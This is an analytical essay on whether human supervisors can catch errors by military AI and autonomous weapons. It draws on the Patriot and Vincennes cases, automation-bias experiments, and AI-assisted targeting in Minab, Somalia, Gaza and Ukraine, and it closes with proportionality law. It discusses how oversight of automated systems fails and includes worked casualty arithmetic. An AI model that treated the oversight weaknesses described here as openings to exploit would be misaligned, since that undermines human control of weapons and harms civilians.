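To intervene effectively, a supervisor has to notice what the machine is doing, understand that it is wrong, have enough time to act, and have a control that stops the action. Wood and Rebera list several reasons this can fail even when a person is formally in charge. The supervisor may not understand the system well, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

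The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions lose concentration and eventually the skill to supervise it. It compares them to the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses. The operators noticed that something was wrong because the screen showed an error message such as "Malfunction 54". But the message did not indicate that the dose was dangerous, and the operators were used to harmless errors, so they pressed a key to continue.

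Time is the easiest of these conditions to check in advance:

*Seconds to spare = seconds until impact − seconds to notice, understand, decide and stop*

As an invented example, suppose a supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to stop the weapon, a total of 40 seconds.

| Situation | Seconds until impact | Seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| A missile 6 km from a ship, flying at 300 metres per second | 20 | −20 |
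| A loitering munition 1.5 km from its target, diving at 50 metres per second | 30 | −10 |
| A drone that shows its target to a supervisor and waits two minutes | 120 | 80 |

No amount of training would let this supervisor judge the first two cases in time. The crew can decide beforehand when to switch on the ship's defensive gun and where it may fire, but those decisions again rely on foresight.

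Even two minutes is enough only if the targets come one at a time. If ten drones each find a target at once, the supervisor can review three of them in that time. The other seven drones hold their fire if each needs approval before it fires (a person "in the loop"), but strike without any review if each fires unless someone stops it (a person "on the loop"). Directive 3000.09 allows either arrangement.

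AI agents can overwhelm a supervisor in the same way. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would have needed about 194 hours. A company can use other software to monitor the agents, and software does not get tired. But Wood and Rebera argue that people notice things nobody could write into a program, and a supervisor needs to notice such things to catch a new kind of error.

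### The Patriot crews who trusted the software

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. Patriot's manufacturer describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

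The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls:

- The electronic signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves worked very badly, as they had in many training exercises.
- Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

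Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of those flights. These shootdowns still accounted for 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, because real targets were also rare, as in the district that the drones searched.

The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

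The Army could have foreseen the misclassifications. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of tests had already revealed the problem, but the warnings never made it into operators' training or procedures. Hawley also describes a culture of trusting the system "without question" and training that emphasised routine drills. So the operators probably did not expect the error, and human supervision did not prevent it.

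Breaking Defense reported that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

### The *Vincennes* crew who misread accurate data

The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down the Iranian airliner in Arkin's example, made nearly the opposite mistake, because they reached the wrong conclusion even though their equipment was right. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how this happened in the seven minutes and five seconds between when they detected the aircraft and when they decided to fire.

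The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Early on, a sailor picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. Another sailor then reported repeatedly that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision.

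Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the *Vincennes*' Aegis combat system had worked as designed. It could not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to make that judgement. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was also heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. That suggests the stress and expectations of the *Vincennes* crew mattered a great deal.

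*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's bias towards the machine with the Navy's bias towards the human. Telling crews to trust their equipment less might have saved the two aircraft in 2003, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to pay more attention to theirs. Supervisors can also add errors, so an army needs to know how many wrong strikes they cause as well as how many they prevent.

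### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied how often people defer to a machine, which single disasters cannot show. The participants, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some partly hidden.

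In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

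The top of that curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study also measured whether people changed their answers, but not whether they were right to. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is a proper use of the system.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at whether people followed bad advice. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials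 with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

This is encouraging, but the cadets may have differed from the public in ways other than their training. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include those in which people kept a first answer that already matched the advice.

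The task was also easier than supervising a weapon in some important ways:

- Participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice. A supervisor often sees the machine's choice first.
- About half of the advice was wrong, while a weapon in service should be right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. If so, supervisors will be worst at catching rare errors.
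- The experiment tested whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they failed to act when nothing alerted them. The second mistake is the one a supervisor makes by letting an autonomous weapon hit the wrong truck.

The advice also contained only an identification, with no argument for it. A language model could add fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well people would supervise such a system. They also cannot settle the disputed claims that officers relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike and that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check targets in Gaza.

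### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator can end up absorbing the blame and protecting the technology and its makers.

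A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her argument. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber had relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that almost never needs intervention, which people are known to do badly.

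Official reviews of the two military cases are less one-sided. Crist issued a letter of censure to the *Vincennes* officer who had passed on the false report, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. Hawley warned against blaming the Patriot operators too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the problem to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

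Blaming the operator can hide a flaw in the equipment. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the Navy's investigation had faulted the *Vincennes* crew, not Aegis. But the large screens in the ship's control room could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, and Crowe wanted the Navy to consider adding a sign to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Elish's argument does not show that supervisors fail to catch errors. But if a company or an army expects the supervisor to take the blame, it has less reason to look for failures before it deploys a system, so relying on a supervisor to make up for a lack of foresight could make that lack worse.

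### Training, displays and time

Supporters of human supervision reply that these problems come from how organisations have used supervisors, and that organisations can fix them. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such training is closer to dealing with unforeseen errors than another drill on a known fault is.

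Better displays could help too, especially if they show how uncertain the machine is. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whereas the comparison group hardly responded. This suggests that trained people would use such information. However, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. Real systems can also mislead people about their accuracy. An experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times.

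Armies can also give supervisors more time per target by adding staff. A supervisor who needs 40 seconds per target can review at most 90 an hour, so an army that wants to check 1,000 targets an hour needs at least 12 supervisors working at once. Many operations can afford that. More staff does not help when a missile is 20 seconds away, and an army under attack may not want to slow down even when it could.

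Supporters can also point to long experience. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, notes that the United States and other countries have for decades used weapons with autonomous functions, including Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. The small number of known disasters counts in favour of supervised defensive weapons.

The supervisors' share of the credit is harder to judge. Armed forces have mostly kept these weapons away from civilians, which would keep civilian deaths low even if the supervisors did nothing. The weapons also rarely fire in combat. American Patriots, for example, had 11 engagements in Iraq. There seems to be no public count of the wrong shots supervisors have stopped.

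### Planting errors

An army could measure how well supervisors catch unforeseen errors by putting trained crews in a simulator for full shifts and secretly planting errors. Some would be kinds the crews had learned about, and others would be new to them. For comparison, the same machine would run without supervisors, and other crews would do the task without the machine. Testers would count the wrong strikes that supervisors stopped, the correct ones they blocked and any wrong ones they added.

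If the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions and presents a decision every 30 seconds, a crew will see an error about every eight hours. Testers would need roughly 100 errors of each type to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that crews catch. That would take about 1,700 hours of crew time, a small expense for a military that plans to buy thousands of weapons.

The most important comparison is between how often crews catch familiar errors and how often they catch new ones. If the rates were about equal, supervision could make up for a lack of foresight. If crews caught the familiar errors but missed the new ones, supervision would mainly catch errors that whoever designed the training had already foreseen.

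Armies should also repeat the test with less time per decision and more weapons per person, because a crew that does well with one drone and two minutes may miss nearly every error with ten drones. They could also plant a few errors during ordinary exercises, which would help show whether a supervisor who has not stopped a shot in a year had an excellent machine or stopped paying attention.

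## Whether AI targeting has raised or lowered civilian harm in war

Armies have used AI to help choose targets in real wars for almost a decade, and evidence from those wars should be more informative than any simulation. Nearly all of it concerns decision-support software, where a person orders each strike, rather than autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, treats the two separately.

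Some evidence carries over between targeting software that advises people and autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon may depend on the same intelligence as human planners, and software that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher on an officer's screen will probably make the same mistake inside a munition. Rates of wrong strikes do not carry over, because human reviewers catch some of the software's errors and add some of their own.

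### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. The prosecutor in Minab put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counted 123 children among the dead.

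The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By early 2016 it had its own entrances, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The school also had a website. But the American target database still listed the site as military.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on *Los Angeles Times* reporting, describes a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late.

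The speed of the campaign left little time to find the error. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review after interviewing officials involved in it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. American forces then hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed targets, but they remained highly confident that the Minab site was military.

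The Pentagon had also cut the civilian-protection team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school. If the team had had four 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent about 29 minutes on each, but one person less than three.

It is less clear how much the Maven Smart System contributed. Maven brings intelligence together on one screen, and in Iran it also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Hindustan Times reports that the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has reported that it gave any such warning about the school.

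Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies people may have missed.

Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave a different emphasis in March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, says that the base had probably been on a list that American staff had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like this. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

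The two accounts are compatible. People put the wrong entry in the database and failed to correct it. According to Bloomberg, other people then had too little time to check the entry, and some assumed the software would check it. AI was probably not the source of the mistake, but relying on it may have led the military to miss a chance to catch it.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its review. The officer in charge submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent (2026), and Central Command kept it. In October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without the review, the public has to weigh claims by unnamed officials against those of a company defending its product.

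### Unforeseeable or merely unforeseen

As far as is known, nobody foresaw that the missiles would hit a school, but somebody could have. Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon, which had far better sources, should have collected and verified the information indicating that a school was there. An American analyst had already done part of that work.

This kind of failure was not new either. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had misidentified the building, and the databases they checked it against had the wrong location for the embassy. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2020 that the target database system had long-standing problems.

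Before the war, the military could have estimated how often such errors occurred by comparing a random sample of the target list with recent satellite images. If 10 of 200 sampled entries had been badly out of date, planners could have expected about 50 such entries among 1,000 targets. They would then have known that the list was unsafe to use without another check, though not that one of the outdated entries was a school.

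The Minab school strike is therefore weak evidence that AI causes unforeseeable harm, and better evidence that fast targeting leads people to skip the checks that would have let them foresee it. It is also of little use for judging weapons that choose their own targets, because a person chose this target. An autonomous munition programmed to attack anything at those coordinates would also have hit the school. One with a camera and a well-designed target profile might not have, because a playground doesn't look like a missile launcher.

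### Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked for a trend in Somalia. In December 2017, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, sent image-recognition software to an airbase there to look for objects such as vehicles in drone video.

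The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
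| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could easily be chance. If the true share had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

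In 2017 the Pentagon also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes and required less certainty that civilians would be safe, according to Oladipo (2026) in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in those countries that also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and accepting harm.

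The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American forces had killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, while the military had confirmed only five. The study's two totals add up to 104, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes reports that Airwars considered too weak for that estimate. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, calls the Airwars data an important source but warns that using it carelessly can lead to wrong conclusions about trends.

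Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either. A comparison with Yemen might help, because the same administration loosened its rules for strikes there in early 2017. If deaths per strike had risen just as much in Yemen without Maven, the rules would be the more likely cause. But the Pentagon would have to disclose whether and when it used Maven there.

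The early software was also inaccurate. According to journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, cited in Bot Mutiny, the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Military Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are no longer recent, and they measure object recognition, not civilian deaths caused by the software.

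In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, the US military's AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

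If Barakat's account is true, the software found a vehicle, as it was supposed to. But without the software, nobody would have seen the van or fired at it.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about AI and civilian deaths concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

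According to these officers, Lavender scored people by how closely their data, such as phone records and contacts, resembled that of known militants. In a sample check, it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Reviewers nevertheless spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army often bombed people at night in their homes, where they were easier to find, and for a time it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

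The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This denial does not rule out that the database also ranked people, and outsiders have not been able to inspect it.

Later investigations supported parts of the report. Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools that Israel's army used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they rely on faulty data and rough approximations. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order at the start of the war let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike and extended such strikes to thousands of lower-ranking fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

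Suppose an army strikes 100 people on such a list at home, and each strike kills five relatives or neighbours (an invented figure). If 10 of the 100 were not militants, the strikes kill 500 + 10 = 510 civilians. Software that made no errors would only reduce the total to 500. If the army instead waited until each man was away from his family, and each strike killed one bystander, the total would be 110 with the same error rate. So if the officers' account is right, the decision to bomb homes caused far more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors.

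Lavender may still have contributed to that decision. An army with a list of 200 commanders can follow each of them and wait for a good moment, but it doesn't have the staff or drones to do that for 37,000 people.

### Drones that finish the attack alone in Ukraine

The closest thing to a record of machines acting alone comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot there steers an attack drone by live video, finds a target and locks on to it. On many drones, software can now follow the target's image and steer the drone into it without the pilot, even if the enemy jams the radio link. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because a person picks the target.

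Autonomous navigation appears to make drones much more likely to hit their targets. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that it had raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, misses would fall from nearly six for every hit to one for every three hits. That could protect civilians near the front, because a drone that misses may explode near their homes.

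But a hit rate measures how often drones reach the targets their pilots chose, whether military or civilian. Neither army seems to have published how often its drones hit the wrong target. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians, whom they could see on video. Such crews will kill more civilians if software makes them more accurate.

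A drone that steers itself to its target can also continue its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. At 100 km/h, it takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If a family comes into view during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

There is much less evidence about drones that find their own targets. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout among the autonomous weapons that use AI. Its maker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone could recognise 64 types of military object and had already attacked on its own on a small scale. No independent count of its hits and errors has appeared.

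Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times interviewed leaves the decision to strike to an operator. One of them, Aero Center, does so to protect civilians. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, told the paper that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure covers targets that the software misses, not civilians it would wrongly attack. But a developer who adjusts the software to report more half-hidden trucks will usually get more false alarms as well.

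### More targets

In the examples from Somalia, Gaza and Iran, the number of strikes rose, and the harm from each strike may also have changed. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

A simple formula separates the two effects:

*Civilian deaths = strikes × (share of wrong targets × deaths per wrong strike + share of right targets × deaths per right strike)*

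Suppose a strike on a wrong target kills ten civilians and a strike on a correct target kills an average of 0.5 bystanders. Before an army gets targeting software, it makes 50 strikes a day, and 4 percent are on wrong targets. The software halves that error rate but lets the army make 300 strikes a day.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per day | 50 | 300 |
| Share on wrong targets | 4% | 2% |
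| Civilians killed by wrong strikes | 20 | 60 |
| Bystanders killed by right strikes | 24 | 147 |
| Civilian deaths per day | 44 | 207 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The average strike now kills about a fifth fewer civilians, but the number of civilians killed per day has more than quadrupled. Most of them die in strikes on correctly identified targets, so better identification does not prevent their deaths.

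Supporters of the software could reply that the war will end sooner. An army with a fixed list of 3,000 targets needs 60 days without the software and ten with it. That means 60 × 44 = 2,640 deaths without it and 10 × 207 = 2,070 with it, so the software saves 570 lives. But if the software also makes the list longer, the benefit shrinks, and with these numbers it disappears once the list grows by more than about 28 percent.

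Target lists seem to grow with AI. Human analysts usually start with the most important and best-documented targets, so later additions are likely to be less valuable and less certain. The error rate may rise as the list gets longer, even if the software is as good as before. The extra targets also add work for a limited number of reviewers. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

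But an increase in strikes may have other causes. In Iran, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault and might have done so without Maven, though perhaps against fewer targets. Air forces also bombed on a huge scale long before they had computers. To say that AI caused the additional strikes, one would have to know how many the same commanders would have ordered without it.

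### Why nobody can settle the comparison yet

Investigators can count the dead after a strike, but there is usually no public record when software recognises a clinic and a planner removes it from the target list. The United States has argued since 2018 that such technology can save civilians in this way. It may be right, but no army seems to have published a count of the strikes it cancelled because of AI, or of the strikes it would never have considered without AI, like the one in Barisha.

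Armies also keep secret which strikes involved AI, and sometimes they may not know. In February 2024, American aircraft struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. An official said Maven had helped select the targets. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him.

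If the people who carried out the strike cannot classify it, outsiders are unlikely to be able to. They can compare periods or wars, as Shabibi did, but armies tend to adopt new software when they change their rules, enemies or pace. The software also changes quickly, so a result from 2019 may not apply to the version in use now.

### Data that would settle it

An army could start by recording AI's part in every target it considers, including those it rejects. The record would include whether a person or the software proposed the target, how old the intelligence was, how long each reviewer spent on the target, and who approved or removed it. Independent investigators who did not know which strikes had involved AI would then visit a random sample of the sites, or study recent images of those they could not reach.

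Such records would already be useful for the war in Iran, where Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Few strikes were made without Maven for comparison, but investigators could check whether targets the software proposed were wrong more or less often than those people had listed years earlier. They would have to compare similar targets, because a radar station is easier to identify than a moving car.

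An army could test what the software itself changes by introducing it in stages, choosing at random which targeting teams get it first and keeping the rules for approving strikes the same for all. It would need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. The study in Somalia had 153 and 64, respectively.

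Researchers would also have to compare how many strikes each group of teams made and how many civilians those strikes killed in total. If the teams with the software made fewer errors per strike, made no more strikes than the other teams, and killed fewer civilians, the case for AI targeting would be strong. If they made three times as many strikes and killed more civilians in total, the army would need to show that the additional strikes had shortened the war or prevented other deaths.

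Much of the evidence on drones in Ukraine may already exist, because crews record the video their drones send back. Independent reviewers could randomly sample attacks with and without automatic final approach, and record what each drone was heading for in its last clear picture. Where jamming had cut off the video, they would need footage from a second drone. Leaving those attacks out would remove the cases in which the software flew alone.

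## What the law requires a commander to foresee

Governments and lawyers agree that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon has to foresee some of the harm it could do, but they disagree about how much foresight is enough and who is responsible if nobody could have foreseen the harm. A commander could not learn how much risk to civilians the law allows by studying records of past strikes, even if those records were perfect.

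### What "may be expected" means

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. Whether an attack violates this rule depends on what the attacker could have known beforehand, not on the harm it caused. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the rule to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that this rule, known as proportionality, binds all states.

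A commander who made every reasonable check does not break the rule if a bus unexpectedly turns into the road. But ignorance of a risk is no defence if the commander could easily have discovered it. The ICRC holds that people planning an attack must do everything feasible to gather information right up to the launch, so an officer can't escape blame by leaving a weapon's test results unread. Foreseeable indirect harm counts even if it is distant or delayed. If a strike on a substation will predictably cut off a hospital's electricity a week later, the attacker must consider the harm to the hospital's patients.

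A different rule applies when a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is lawful, so an attacker who does this and still makes an honest mistake has not violated it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the diplomats who drafted the article rejected a version that required attackers to "ensure" they had identified the target correctly, because nobody can guarantee that.

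States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey, Norway requires that this be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, attackers should seek more information even if their doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic.

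The choice of standard matters a great deal for targeting software. In the earlier example of drones over a district, just under half of the matches were military trucks, so a match alone would fail even Norway's test. At the military depot, 99 percent of matches were correct, so a match there would probably satisfy every standard except the ICRC's.

### Every possible strike, or a reasonable estimate

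According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon must make sure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. This covers the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including any change in circumstances that the user could reasonably foresee. The ICRC reasons that the law applies to people, and that activating the weapon is a person's last decision. It therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, much as an existing treaty on mines applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay the mines.

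On the opposing view, a commander needs only a reasonable estimate of the overall pattern of harm, as with artillery. Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Sari cites, thinks planners can be far from an attack in time and place if they set the criteria the machine applies and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, whom Sari also cites, argue that the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage and how bad a mistake would be.

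A related dispute is whether an attacker can count the military advantage from other strikes when justifying a harmful one. Suppose an army launches ten munitions against an air-defence network. Nine destroy radars and harm no civilians, and the tenth destroys a minor radar and kills 15 people. The tenth strike looks excessive on its own, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several other countries say that attackers should weigh the military advantage of the attack as a whole, which might include opening a safe route for aircraft. The ICRC accepts this if the strikes serve a single objective, such as destroying that network. If they don't, it wants the attacker to justify each strike separately.

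### Both tests on one munition

Sari uses the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. It flies to an area its operator has chosen, compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library of enemy systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

Suppose a commander wants to launch one Harpy at an air-defence radar somewhere in a coastal district. Intelligence staff estimate where the radar might be and how many civilians a strike at each possible location would kill. The figures are invented.

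| Where the radar might be | Chance | Civilian deaths if the munition strikes there | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Edge of a village | 9% | 3 | 0.27 |
| Hospital car park | 1% | 40 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.76** |

A commander who relies on the overall estimate expects less than one civilian death. That would probably be proportionate to the military advantage of destroying a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles, so the launch could go ahead.

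The attack would fail the ICRC's test because one possible strike would kill 40 people at a hospital to destroy a single radar. The commander would have to remove the hospital from the search area, which lowers the expected deaths from 0.76 to 0.36 and gives up only a 1 percent chance of destroying the radar.

The ICRC's test gives the better result here, but a careful commander who takes the opposing view should reach the same result, because the law already requires all feasible precautions and redrawing a search area is easy. The ICRC adds that these precautions may rule out an autonomous weapon if another weapon would let a person intervene to reduce the harm. If a drone with a camera and a pilot were available, the commander might have to use that instead.

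The tests differ more when the commander can't eliminate the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Harpy mistakes a civilian weather radar for an enemy one and kills two people. This adds only 0.002 expected deaths to the overall estimate. But a literal reading of "any and all possible strikes" would forbid this launch and nearly every other, since no targeting software has an error rate of zero.

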